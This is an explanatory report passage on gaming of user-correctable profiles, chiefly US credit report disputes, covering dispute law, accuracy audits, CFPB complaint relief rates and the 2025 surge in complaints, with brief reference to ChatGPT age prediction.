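# User-correctable AI profiles and strategic gaming

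## What a correctable profile is, and how credit report disputes work

A user-correctable profile is a stored description of a person that the person can ask its keeper to change. Lenders, employers, advertisers and online services use such profiles to decide whether to grant a loan, whom to interview, which advertisement to show, or whether to let someone see adult material. Software now produces much of the content by estimating a person's age, interests or reliability from traces such as payment dates or hours of activity, and some of those estimates are wrong. A right to correct helps people whose profiles are wrong, but it also gives others a way to erase true information that counts against them or insert false information in their favour. This is gaming, which means changing the information a system uses without changing the underlying facts. The longest record of both effects comes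 from the United States, where people have had a legal right to dispute their credit reports since 1971.

### The vocabulary, with two examples

A credit report is a file that a credit bureau compiles on a person from what lenders and others send it. The three nationwide bureaus in the US are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. According to the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006), the file generally holds identifying details, the history of each loan, public records such as bankruptcies, debts in collection, and a list of those who asked to see it.

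The AI example is the age category that OpenAI assigns to ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, as of late November 2026, a model uses signals such as the topics a person discusses, what time of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the user's stated age. The model's estimate can move an account into a restricted version for teenagers even if the holder gave an adult birth date at sign-up. An adult who objects goes to Persona, an outside identity-checking company, and supplies a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the person is 18 or older, OpenAI lifts the restrictions and stops running the prediction on that account.

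| Term | Meaning | Credit reporting | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | A stored description of a person that a system uses to decide something about them | The credit report | The account's age category and the data behind it |
| Profile keeper | The organisation that holds the profile and decides whether to change it | Experian | OpenAI |
| Recorded fact | An entry that someone can check against a source | A missed payment in March | The date on which the holder opened the account |
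| Inference | An entry that a model derived or predicted | A credit score | "Probably under 18" |
| Dispute | A person's formal request that the keeper correct or remove an entry | A letter stating that the March payment arrived on time | A request for an age check through Persona |

Some inferences are easier to check than others. A passport can settle someone's age, but no document can settle whether a borrower will repay when the lender has to decide. Even an age check doesn't always establish someone's actual age. OpenAI receives either a date of birth or a new age prediction from Persona, so an adult may overturn one inference with another.

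### Why the credit report, and where the comparison is weak

Before 1970, credit bureaus relied partly on investigators who asked about people's reputations, and the results were often unreliable. According to Lyons's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Consumer Credit Information System*, no federal statute governed the reports and only one state had its own law. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill that became the Fair Credit Reporting Act, told the Senate that inaccurate or misleading information was the most serious problem, but conceded that nobody could expect complete accuracy. Congress left much of the work of finding errors to the people the reports described.

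Congress later made that arrangement stricter in two rounds of amendments, which the FTC's *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011) traces. In 1996 Congress set a thirty-day limit on investigations and, for the first time, put duties on furnishers (the lenders, debt collectors and other businesses that supply entries to a bureau). In 2003 it gave everyone a free report each year from the nationwide bureaus and created a special remedy for victims of identity theft.

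Credit files are correctable profiles on a very large scale, and honest people, bureaus and would-be cheats have had half a century to learn the rules. The FTC and Federal Reserve Board reported that by 2006 each of the three bureaus held records on about 210 million people, and more than 30,000 furnishers sent the bureaus some four billion updates a month. In 2003 the bureaus sent people 57.4 million copies of their own files, and 12.5 million of those copies led to an investigation. Californian and European privacy laws now give broader rights to correct personal data, but they are newer.

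The comparison with AI profiles is particularly weak in one respect, because a credit dispute covers the recorded facts in the file but not the score that a model computes from them. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* defines a credit score as a number or category from a statistical tool that lenders use to predict behaviour such as default, which makes it an inference in the sense above. A bureau that shows a person their file need not include a score, but must supply one on request, with up to four key factors that lowered it, and a fifth if the number of recent enquiries also lowered it. A bureau that only distributes another firm's score has no duty under these provisions to process a dispute about it, and need only say who developed it. This exemption does not cover bureaus that develop or modify the score. Bureaus need not keep scores on file, since software can calculate one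 each time a lender asks.

A person can therefore change a credit score only by changing the data that goes into it. If the bureau deletes a late payment, the next calculation leaves it out. Someone whose entries are all correct has nothing to dispute, even if the model rates them too harshly. OpenAI's age check instead lets an adult contest the conclusion directly, without having to argue about topics or hours of use. Credit reports provide strong evidence about what happens when people can challenge facts, but only indirect evidence about challenges to a model's judgement.

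### A dispute, step by step

The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* sets out the current procedure. For example, a borrower could use it to dispute a payment that a bank reported as late but the borrower believes arrived on time.

The borrower notifies the bureau, free of charge. If the bureau deletes the entry within three business days, it tells the borrower by telephone, confirms in writing, and can skip most of the remaining steps. Otherwise it has five business days to notify the furnisher, here the bank, and must pass on all relevant information the borrower sent.

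People have long complained that too little information gets through at that step. As the FTC and Federal Reserve Board described the practice before the 2003 amendments took full effect, a clerk typically reduced the dispute to one or two of twenty-six codes, such as "Not his/hers", with an optional field for free text, and sent them through a shared electronic system called e-OSCAR. Consumer groups objected that bureaus did not forward supporting documents such as billing statements. The Consumer Data Industry Association, the bureaus' trade body, replied that most disputes came without documents and that some of the documents people did send were not genuine. It showed the agencies the full list of codes but would not let them publish it, fearing that credit repair companies (businesses that dispute entries on other people's reports for a fee) would use it to get accurate entries removed.

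The furnisher then checks the dispute against its own records and confirms the entry, corrects it, or asks the bureau to delete it. The bureau must finish within thirty days of receiving the dispute. If the borrower sends further relevant information during that time, the bureau may take up to fifteen more days, unless it has already found the entry wrong or impossible to verify.

After investigating a dispute, the bureau must delete or modify any entry that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. It reports the result in writing within five business days and encloses a revised credit report. The bureau may restore a deleted entry only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and must then tell the borrower within five business days.

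The verification rule matters most for gaming. A bureau has no duty to remove accurate negative information unless it is out of date or the bureau cannot verify it. A true entry can therefore be removed because the bank lost its records or did not reply. TransUnion told the agencies that it automatically deleted a disputed entry if no response came within twenty-eight days. The verification rule protects people wronged by a careless lender, because the burden of proof does not fall on the person with the fewest records. It also rewards false disputes, which ask a bureau to change or remove a correct entry, when the furnisher is slow to respond.

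If the investigation does not resolve the dispute, the borrower may add a statement to the file. The bureau can limit it to one hundred words if it helps the borrower write a clear summary. Later reports that contain the entry must mark it as disputed and include the statement or a fair summary of it, unless the bureau has reasonable grounds to think the statement is frivolous or irrelevant. Because the original entry stays beside the statement, adding one offers little to a borrower trying to game the system and may do little for an honest borrower. TransUnion put the number of statements at about 4% of the number of files it disclosed to people, and some people who wrote to the agencies doubted that the statements were useful.

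### Frivolous disputes and the identity-theft block

Congress gave bureaus one general way to screen out disputes. Under the U.S. Code, a bureau may stop investigating if it "reasonably determines that the dispute by the consumer is frivolous or irrelevant". The grounds include "a failure by a consumer to provide sufficient information" for an investigation. The bureau must notify the person within five business days, give its reasons and identify what information it still needs.

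The filter for frivolous disputes dates from 1970, though its wording has changed. Under the original Act, contradictory information in a person's file was not, by itself, reasonable grounds for calling a dispute frivolous. In 1996 Congress removed that provision and added insufficient information as a ground. This is the section's only example of a frivolous dispute, and Congress has never defined the term there. A credit bureau can therefore dismiss a true dispute that says only "this is wrong" and investigate a false one that names the account and gives a plausible reason. According to the 2006 report, TransUnion told the agencies that it might treat a repeat of a recent dispute as frivolous if it included no new information.

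Identity theft has a separate and faster route, which Congress added in 2003. Under the U.S. Code's *Block of information resulting from identity theft* (2024), a bureau must stop reporting an entry within four business days of receiving four things:

- proof of the person's identity;
- a copy of an identity theft report;
- a note of which entries resulted from the theft;
- a statement that those entries do not relate to any transaction by the person.

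Unlike in an ordinary dispute, the bureau does not have to wait for the furnisher's view before it blocks the entry. It may refuse or undo a block if it reasonably determines that someone made an error, that the person misrepresented a material fact, or that the person obtained goods, services or money from the transaction. Until it has grounds for such a finding, the claimant's own documents are enough to support the block. Victims need this speed because a thief's unpaid loans can immediately keep them from getting credit. But the process also creates an opportunity for credit washing, the removal of accurate negative entries through false claims, usually of identity theft.

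An identity theft report is easy to obtain. The FTC's website IdentityTheft.gov produces one from the details a person enters. The site received more than 1.9 million complaints in its first four years, according to the FTC's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Efforts to Promote Consumer Report Accuracy and Disputes* (2020), but that total does not separate real victims from people washing their credit.

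### A yardstick for surviving gaming

Whether a right to correct survives gaming depends on the test used. The simplest test is whether disputes fix more entries than they make wrong. The arithmetic below is an illustration that uses acceptance rates chosen for convenience, not measured ones.

Let g be the share of disputes that are false. Let a1 be the rate at which the keeper accepts true disputes, and a0 the rate at which it accepts false ones. Out of N disputes, the keeper fixes N(1 − g)a1 wrong entries and spoils N·g·a0 correct ones. Correction raises accuracy only while

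(1 − g)a1 > g·a0, or equivalently g < a1 / (a1 + a0).

Take 1,000 disputes with a1 = 0.7 and a0 = 0.3. Break-even falls at g = 0.7.

| Share false (g) | True disputes | False disputes | Entries fixed | Entries spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 600 | 400 | 420 | 120 | +300 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 700 | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 800 | 140 | 240 | −100 |

Break-even depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so a keeper that cuts both by the same proportion can't tolerate a larger share of false disputes. If it could cut a0 to 0.1 and leave a1 at 0.7, correction would break even when 87.5% of disputes were false. If the stricter checks also lowered a1 to 0.2, break-even would fall to about 67%, slightly below its level before the change, and the keeper would correct far fewer real errors. A keeper that cannot tell true disputes from false ones accepts both at the same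 rate, so its break-even is 50% however strict it is.

Published dispute statistics seldom show these quantities. The FTC and Federal Reserve Board reported the outcomes of disputes that went through e-OSCAR in the first five months of 2004. Furnishers had the entry modified in 53.64% of cases, confirmed it in 22.37% and had it deleted in 17.74%. In 6.27%, the bureau deleted the entry because the furnisher never answered. More than three quarters of disputes therefore ended in some change, but a1 and a0 can't be calculated from that figure because it mixes true and false disputes. Some modifications may only have updated an entry, and the trade association said there was no way to determine whether the entries deleted for lack of a reply were accurate. The same problem arises in the illustration, where the keeper accepts 540 disputes in all at g = 0.4. A keeper that accepted 54% of disputes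 at random would report the same total while fixing 324 entries and spoiling 216.

The count also gives every entry equal weight. A false default can keep a family from getting a mortgage, while the loss from erasing a true one falls on lenders and, through the price of credit, on other borrowers. If fixing a wrong entry does twice as much good as spoiling a correct one does harm, break-even in the example rises from 70% to about 82%, and the 80% case becomes a net gain. A lender might weigh the harms the opposite way. The count leaves out the cost of handling disputes, which bureaus and furnishers pay even for disputes they reject. At g = 0.8 they process 1,000 disputes to fix 140 entries.

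Honest people who never file are the hardest omission to repair. Lyons cites a 2012 study in which only 38% of respondents had requested their credit report in the previous twelve months. People who find a small error may decide that a dispute is not worth the trouble, and hardly anyone contests an error in their own favour. Similarly, a sixteen-year-old whom OpenAI's model takes for an adult has little reason to complain. When people with real errors don't file, the errors stay in the files and g rises, because g is a share of filed disputes. In the example with 800 false disputes and 200 true ones, correction does net harm. If 200 more people with real errors had filed, the keeper would have fixed 280 entries, more than the 240 it would still have spoiled.

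## Accuracy audits and dispute outcomes: how many errors exist and how many are fixed

The credit bureaus' statistics cover only people who file disputes, so they can't show how many wrong entries nobody challenges. To count those, researchers have to choose people whether or not they have complained, and go through their files with them. In 2003 Congress ordered a national study of this kind, and the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) gives its main results.

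Earlier estimates of errors varied widely. In 1992 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, working for the bureaus' trade association, studied people whom lenders had turned down. Only 8% of them had asked for a copy of their report, and 3% of those who received one got the refusal reversed. By that measure, errors caused 0.24% of the refusals. In 2004 the consumer group US PIRG reported that 79% of the credit reports it surveyed contained serious errors or other mistakes. Andersen's figure missed errors in the reports of people who never checked them, while US PIRG counted any inaccuracy, however little it mattered to a lender.

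### The FTC audit

The FTC mailed invitations to people chosen to match the national distribution of credit scores and asked them to register online. Only 3.9% responded, which the FTC thought might be because credit reports are private. It found that, on most factors that affect a score, participants were similar to people who had not responded, and it expected any bias to be modest. But people who volunteer to spend time on their credit reports may be more careful than average.

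The FTC hired researchers from two universities, who obtained 2,968 credit reports for 1,001 people, roughly one from each bureau per person. A researcher reviewed the reports with each participant for potentially material errors. These were alleged mistakes in the kinds of information used to calculate a credit score, such as a late payment or a debt in collection, so a wrong address did not count.

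When a participant decided to dispute something in a credit report, an analyst at the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which produces the FICO score, calculated a provisional score from a frozen copy of the report as if every allegation were true. The participant then filed an ordinary dispute with the bureau, and the researchers obtained a new report after at least eight weeks. They used the provisional score if the bureau had made every change and kept the original score if it had made none. If it had made only some, FICO scored the report again. Because FICO worked from a frozen copy, a correction that one bureau passed on to another could not affect the result.

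| Outcome | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one potentially material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had changes that settled all their disputes | 97 | 9.7% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier for car loans | 52 | 5.2% |

For more than half of the 129 people, the largest score change on any report was under 20 points. But lenders sort borrowers into tiers, so a one-point change at a boundary can matter more than a 25-point change in the middle of a tier. The 52 people who moved up a tier might have got a cheaper car loan. If the sample is representative, about ten million of the roughly 200 million people with credit files could also have moved up a tier.

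The FTC called an error confirmed when the bureau changed the report after a dispute. This was practical, but it doesn't establish whether the report was wrong. A bureau will delete an account it can't confirm with the lender, even if the borrower only wanted the balance corrected. It may also leave a real error in place because the lender stands by it. The FTC therefore gave a range for the share of people with confirmed errors, from 10% if it counted only those who got every change they asked for to 21% if it counted those who got any change. Treating every allegation as true would raise the share to 26% and the number of reports with changed scores from 211 to 363.

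Participants in the audit mostly disputed negative entries, and the FTC said it could not provide information on how common errors in people's favour were. The audit therefore measures how often credit reports contain errors that harm people, rather than their overall error rate.

### The people whose disputes failed

Of the 262 people who filed disputes, 56 got no changes and another 109 got only some of the changes they asked for. Either the bureaus had refused to fix real errors or the participants had been mistaken. The FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) gives the results of interviews, held a year later, with 121 people who still had a disputed entry on file.

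Thirty-seven of the 121 people (31%) now accepted that the original entry was correct. The other 84 still thought at least one entry was wrong. Of those, 38 planned to keep disputing, 42 planned to give up and four were undecided. The most common reason for giving up was that the error was unimportant or the person had lost interest, followed by lack of time. Forty per cent of the 121 said the bureau had never told them the entry would stay, and about half of those who recalled a notice said it gave no explanation.

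These answers show that honest people also file false disputes. If the 31% held for everyone whose disputes had partly or wholly failed, about a fifth of all filers would have disputed something they later accepted as correct. This estimate is rough because it relies on what people said a year later, and some may have accepted the bureau's answer because they were tired of disputing it. Still, a bureau can't treat every false dispute as an attempt to cheat, and it is right to reject some disputes from honest people.

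The researchers also obtained new reports for 202 people whose files the bureaus had changed, to check whether the corrections lasted. A deleted negative entry had come back in only two cases. The result of a successful dispute therefore almost always lasts, even when the claim was false.

### The industry-funded study

In 2011 the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a private consulting group, published a similar study with funding from the bureaus' trade association. According to the FTC, PERC also had people check their own reports and file real disputes, but it gave them a guidebook and a list of frequently asked questions instead of help from an expert. Most participants looked at only one report.

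| | FTC (2012) | PERC (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,001 | 2,338 |
| Response rate | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Help in finding errors | Review with a researcher | Guidebook |
| Reports that participants disputed | 19% | 12.7% |
| Reports whose score rose | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| Reports that changed risk tier | 2.2%, all to a better tier | 0.51% |

The industry-funded PERC study has lower figures on every outcome, but its funding may not be the reason. PERC's participants saw possible errors in 19.2% of reports and left about a third of those undisputed, despite reminders and extra incentives. People are less likely to dispute errors without an expert's help. PERC also defined its risk tiers using a different scoring system, VantageScore, so the two studies' tier figures are not strictly comparable. One bureau could identify disputes from PERC's participants and might have treated them better,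 but PERC found no noticeable difference between that bureau's results and those of the other two.

PERC reported that 86% of the disputed accounts were modified in some way, but warned that a modification does not prove an error. In the FTC audit, the bureaus changed 395 of 708 disputed account entries (56%) and 267 of 502 disputed collection entries (53%). The difference between 86% and 56% is probably partly due to how each study counted a change.

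### Why coached disputes reveal little about gaming

The FTC's participants joined in response to a letter rather than to remove a particular entry. A researcher went through each item with them and warned them that a dispute might lower their score. Participants could still have lied, for example by denying that an account was theirs, but the study gave dishonest people no special reason to take part.

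The larger difficulty is that the FTC sampled people, whereas a bureau receives disputes, and some people file far more of them than others. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people have one real error each, and that 40 of them dispute it. Another five people want to erase accurate records of late payments, and each files twenty disputes. An auditor would have to interview about 200 people to meet one of those five, but the bureau would receive 140 disputes, 100 of them (71%) false. In this invented example, an accurate audit of the population could miss most of the disputes a bureau receives.

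The audit still helps estimate a1, the rate at which a keeper accepts true disputes in the break-even formula. Bureaus changed about 55% of the entries that mostly honest people disputed, so a1 was probably at least 55% per entry. The audit gives no figure for a0, the rate at which bureaus accept false disputes.

In 2003 the trade association told Congress that between 10.5% and 54% of about four million disputes a year concerned actual errors. If so, the false share, g, was between 46% and 89.5%. This range may be too high, because some of the other disputes may have led to updates of entries that were right when the lender sent them, and the association had an interest in a low error count. With a1 at 55% and g at 46%, correction would raise accuracy if bureaus accepted up to about 65% of false disputes. With g at 89.5%, they could accept only about 6%.

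### When the furnisher doesn't answer

The FTC and Federal Reserve Board published dispute outcomes for early 2004 that cover all kinds of disputes, including any false ones. The outcomes also show how much a bureau knows about an entry when it decides a dispute.

| Outcome, January to May 2004 | Share of disputes | What the bureau learned about the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau modified it on the furnisher's instructions | 53.64% | It was wrong, or merely out of date |
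| Furnisher verified it as reported | 22.37% | It matched the furnisher's records |
| Bureau deleted it on the furnisher's instructions | 17.74% | The furnisher no longer stood by it |
| Bureau deleted it because the furnisher did not answer in time | 6.27% | Nothing |

In the last group, the bureau accepts every dispute, so the acceptance rates for true disputes (a1) and false disputes (a0) are both 100%. Deleting items when no one responds makes the files more accurate only if more than half of the disputes in that group are true, and nobody knows what share is true.

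Furnishers that still used paper were more likely to leave disputes unanswered. In July 2004, furnishers on e-OSCAR, the shared electronic system, answered 94% of one bureau's disputes by the end of the month, while those using paper answered 82%. The bureaus planned to make all furnishers use e-OSCAR, and several said they would refuse to pay the fee. If they did, anyone who disputed one of their entries would have won automatically.

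The earlier illustration can be used to estimate the effect on the break-even point. In it, a bureau accepted 70% of true disputes and 10% of false ones, and could tolerate up to 87.5% of disputes being false. This estimate assumes those acceptance rates apply only when the furnisher answers.

| Share of disputes with no answer | a1 | a0 | Break-even false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 10% | 87.5% |
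| 6% | 72% | 15% | 82% |
| 18% | 75% | 26% | 74% |

Silence barely helps honest people in this example, because most of them would have won anyway. But at 18%, the rate of silence among paper furnishers, it more than doubles the success rate of false disputes.

Repeating a dispute makes this worse. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting no answer, someone who filed the same false dispute ten times would have a 46% chance of getting the entry deleted at least once. If the chance per attempt were 18%, that would rise to 86%. In practice some furnishers always answer and others seldom do, so repetition probably helps less than this. TransUnion, which could dismiss repeat disputes as frivolous, said they made up about 5% of its disputes. But the people who persist aren't necessarily the ones who are right. Half of the people in the FTC's follow-up who still believed they had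 an error planned to give up, while a business that charges for disputes has an incentive to try again.

### Who disputes, and what they dispute

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collected 2011 figures from all three credit bureaus. According to FI Showroom's *CFPB* (2012), a trade-press summary of the study, people contacted the credit bureaus about eight million times that year and disputed 32 to 38 million items, or four to five per contact. The credit bureaus settled 15% of the items themselves and passed the rest to furnishers. Fewer than one in five people with a file obtained a copy of their report in a year.

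Almost 40% of the disputes concerned debts in collection, which people were five times as likely to dispute as mortgage entries. People have an incentive to dispute any negative information, as the industry suggested, but this includes honest people, who have more reason to check an entry that is keeping them from getting a loan. Collection entries also made up roughly a third of the errors that the FTC's coached participants alleged, and the bureaus changed them almost as often as ordinary account entries. One would therefore expect a large share of disputes to concern collections even without gaming.

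The same ambiguity affects the evidence on who files disputes. In November 2021 Ryan Sandler of the CFPB published a study of a sample of records from one bureau. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2022), the study found that people with disputes on their reports were more likely to live in neighbourhoods where most residents were Black or Hispanic. The agency had also found that communities of colour and lower-income communities tended to send it more complaints about credit reporting. People there could face more errors, have more negative entries, or apply for credit on terms that make each entry matter more. Credit repair companies may also advertise more heavily to them. Dispute counts can't separate these explanations, so a high rate of disputes in a neighbourhood is no evidence that they are false. A filter that treated a high rate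 as suspicious would penalise residents for other people's gaming, even though they may have the most errors to fix.

### Relief on complaints, 2019 to 2025

Someone whose dispute has failed can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the credit bureau. The law requires the credit bureau to review complaints about inaccurate entries from people who appear to have disputed them already, and to report what it did. The CFPB calls these covered complaints. It counts a complaint as ending in relief when the credit bureau closes it under a category for concrete action on the person's behalf, usually a change to the report.

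Under an earlier version of this system, run by the FTC, the credit bureaus reviewed complaints about more than 17,000 disputed items from 2004 to 2007 and settled 10,600 of them (about 62%) as the person had asked. The CFPB reports that the bureaus gave relief on nearly 25% of covered complaints in 2019 and on fewer than 2% in 2021.

The fall in relief is hard to attribute to a sudden loss of merit, because the bureaus changed how they replied at the same time. From about April 2020, roughly half of covered complaints received a form letter saying that the bureau suspected a third party had submitted the complaint. Another 30% received one saying that the bureau would handle the matter as a dispute. All three bureaus were soon closing complaints in under ten days, whereas Equifax and Experian had previously taken more than three weeks. When a bureau forwarded a complaint to its dispute department,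 it closed the complaint before anyone knew the outcome, so some of those people may have won their disputes without appearing in the relief figures.

The CFPB published its criticism in January 2022, and the bureaus changed course that year. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023), TransUnion then reported relief on most covered complaints and Experian on nearly half. To check that the change came from policy rather than new staff, the agency compared only individually written replies by employees who had worked in both periods. The relief rate in these replies rose from 14% under the strict screening to more than 56% after it.

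The CFPB took this as evidence against the screening. If the screens had removed mostly baseless complaints, the ones that got through should have had a higher success rate than an unscreened group, but their rate was much lower. This is good evidence that the screens did not select for merit, though it does not show that the later rate was correct, because a company under public criticism may grant doubtful requests as well as sound ones.

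### How reliable the relief category is

Companies choose the category themselves and have not used it consistently. The CFPB examined complaints from July 2022 in which a person had sent the same description and attachments to all three bureaus on the same day. It then searched the written replies for words such as "update", "remove" and "delete".

| Bureau | Complaints | Reported as relief | Replies whose wording suggests relief |
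|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 8,693 | 53 (0.6%) | 4,415 (51%) |
| Experian | 8,454 | 2,441 (29%) | 2,327 (28%) |
| TransUnion | 8,685 | 3,876 (45%) | 3,614 (42%) |

Judged by the official category alone, Equifax appeared to have helped almost nobody. The word search is also imperfect, because it included phrases saying that an entry was not on file, which doesn't necessarily mean that anything was changed.

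Bureaus that received the same complaint gave different answers. One person complained about seven accounts that they said a relative had opened in their name. TransUnion verified one, updated two and deleted the rest. Experian confirmed all but one with the lenders, and Equifax said it had begun an investigation. Some differences are legitimate, since a lender may report to one bureau and not another. But identical complaints succeeded 29% of the time at one company and 45% at another, which should not happen if merit alone decided the outcome.

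A change to a credit file does not always correct it. One person who asked Equifax to remove old addresses reported that it had deleted the current address and kept the wrong one. Equifax had described the change as an update.

The companies differ just as widely on how often people had already disputed the problem. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax had a record of a prior dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was usually higher than the share people reported.

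### Does enforcement drive acceptance?

By 2024 relief had settled well above its 2021 level. The change of government in January 2025 then allowed a rough test of whether the credit bureaus were responding to the merits of complaints or to pressure from the regulator. Days before President Trump took office, Equifax accepted a binding settlement with the CFPB over how it investigated disputes. It paid $15 million and agreed to improve its online dispute form, stop relying on faulty information from creditors and stop automatically dismissing repeated disputes. It had about a year to make many of the changes and must comply for five years after that. The CFPB sued Experian at about the same time, alleging that it mishandled disputes. Experian denies the claims, and the case was still active in early 2026. In February 2025 the CFPB's new acting director ordered the agency to stop nearly all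 of its work.

ProPublica (2026), a non-profit news organisation, found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in people's favour in 2024 but under 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and was roughly half its earlier level by October. Equifax, the only one of the three under the new order, showed no similar decline.

The pattern fits the view that enforcement drives acceptance, but it covers only three companies in a single year. The Equifax order did not mention CFPB complaints, so its effect on them would have been indirect. Experian's rate collapsed while it was defending a federal lawsuit, so a pending case evidently did not have the effect of a binding order. Experian had reported relief on nearly half of covered complaints in 2022. If that figure is comparable with ProPublica's, much of Experian's decline came before the government changed.

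The bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate, including a large volume from credit repair companies. Complaint numbers had grown enormously by then, and if most of the new ones were baseless, a falling relief rate would be appropriate. But Equifax's relief rate doesn't fit this explanation. From 2018 to 2020, more than 85% of covered complaints came from people who had complained about more than one bureau. If that overlap still held in 2025, Equifax would also have received many of the baseless complaints, and its relief rate should have fallen too.

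TransUnion gave a more specific explanation, saying that it now sends third-party complaints with too little documentation to an internal channel for review. A correction made there would not count as relief, and the outcomes of internal disputes are not public. Experian did not answer ProPublica's specific questions about its decline, but the CFPB's 2025 report shows that Experian was increasingly using administrative responses, which let a company close a complaint without addressing its substance.

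The bureaus may also have too few staff to decide every dispute on its merits. The CFPB published figures the bureaus gave to a congressional inquiry on how many people handled complaints and disputes.

| Bureau | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Change, 2019 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax | 1,300 | 1,270 | 1,040 | −20% |
| Experian | 550 | 582 | 730 | +33% |
| TransUnion | 255 | 223 | 171 | −33% |

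Equifax attributed its reduction to automation. According to ProPublica, TransUnion's 171 workers in 2021 were responsible for disputes covering 38 million items, about as many as all three bureaus had received ten years earlier. That is more than 220,000 items per worker per year, or about one every 30 seconds of working time. Software and furnishers did most of the checking, so no worker decided cases at that pace, but staff with so little time per item could weigh the evidence in at most a small share of disputes. TransUnion says it has since added staff.

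The replies were often standardised as well. The CFPB's 2025 report compared the bureaus by how many of their replies were identical or nearly identical to more than 1,000 others. A standard reply can be a sensible answer to a standard complaint, but not to one like that of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whom ProPublica interviewed. Her credit score fell by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband. She sent documents showing this, and the manager of the loan account confirmed it, but all three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers.

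Nobody knows how many complaints to Experian were false, but its figures put an upper limit on the share of true complaints it can have granted. If it granted no more than 1% of all complaints in 2025, and a share g of them were false, it granted at most 0.01 / (1 − g) of the true ones. If 80% were false, for example, it granted at most 5% of the true ones. It could have granted nearly all the true complaints only if about 99% of complaints were false. In that case, unless the share of false complaints changed sharply in a year, Experian granted about 19% of false complaints in 2024.

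## Complaint counts and text analysis: how much of the surge is manufactured

The credit bureaus defend their low relief rates by saying that many complaints to the CFPB are illegitimate. The evidence is the growth in complaints, the repetition in their text and the bureaus' own suspicions. All three are better evidence that a complaint was manufactured, meaning that its text came from a template, a business or a program, than that it is false. People can copy a letter from the internet or write their own whether or not the error is real.

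### Six million complaints

The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives the following totals for complaints of all kinds.

| Year | Complaints | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 times |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.7 times |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 1.9 times |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 2.1 times |

About 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting, up from roughly 155,000 in 2019, and 5.1 million of them named Equifax, Experian or TransUnion. Complaints about everything else grew about fourfold, partly because of disputes over credit reports. The CFPB found that debt collection complaints rose mainly because people objected to collections that appeared on their credit reports.

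The number of people who complained is much smaller than the number of complaints. Since April 2017, the CFPB has let people name up to four companies in one submission, and it counts a complaint for each. If everyone who complained about the bureaus named all three, the 5.1 million complaints came from 1.7 million submissions, and some people submitted more than once.

That is still a small number next to the 20 to 42 million people who have grounds to complain if the FTC audit's error rate of 10% to 21% still holds. The surge could therefore come largely from people with real errors who had never complained before. Its size can't rule this out, so evidence of gaming has to come from who files and what they write.

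In 2025, Georgia had one credit reporting complaint for every 23 residents, and Vermont had one for every 670. Credit files in Georgia are surely not thirty times worse, so the gap suggests that someone is promoting the complaint process in some places and not others. The promoters might be credit repair companies, or neighbours who had a real error fixed. Some of the gap may also reflect how many people are seeking credit or have debts in collection.

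### The causes the CFPB names

In its annual report, the CFPB names credit repair companies, people who give credit advice on social media, and new technologies such as large language models and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) as causes of the surge. A CFPB statement of June 2026 adds businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information. The agency says the causes sometimes overlap, and it has not published the share of complaints due to each. Separate shares would be hard to define, because one credit repair company can advertise on TikTok, sell a template there and use a language model to write it.

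Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Language models may have contributed to the later growth, but they did not start the surge.

The bureaus also reported non-monetary relief on more complaints as the numbers rose, from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. The CFPB described this as more updates and deletions of inaccurate entries, but some of the extra 800,000 may be false disputes that succeeded.

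### Suspected fraud, mostly at one bureau

A company that suspects a complaint can return it to the CFPB instead of answering it. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected the person of fraud, either with a financial product or in the complaint itself. They returned another 63,200 because of an unauthorised third party, and 302,200 as duplicates, which the CFPB leaves out of its totals.

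One nationwide bureau returned at least 423,000 complaints as suspected fraud, more than 90% of all such returns. That is about a quarter of the complaints it received, if the three bureaus received equal numbers. The other two bureaus and thousands of other companies together returned fewer than 47,000. The CFPB does not name the bureau, but it could be Experian, whose use of administrative responses has grown.

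Differences in fraud are unlikely to explain this gap, because one submission can go to all three bureaus and many do. It is more likely that the bureaus apply different standards. The CFPB said in June 2026 that companies had used the categories for returning complaints in different ways. The total therefore depends heavily on whose standard one adopts:

- If all three bureaus had returned complaints at the rate of the strictest one, they would have returned about 1.27 million, or a quarter of the complaints about them.
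- If the strictest bureau had followed the other two, the three would have returned at most about 70,000, or 1.4%.

Neither figure measures fraud, since a return records only a company's suspicion and the CFPB does not rule on individual complaints. Suspicion was also a poor indicator of whether a complaint had merit when the bureaus screened complaints in 2020 and 2021.

### One text, thousands of complaints

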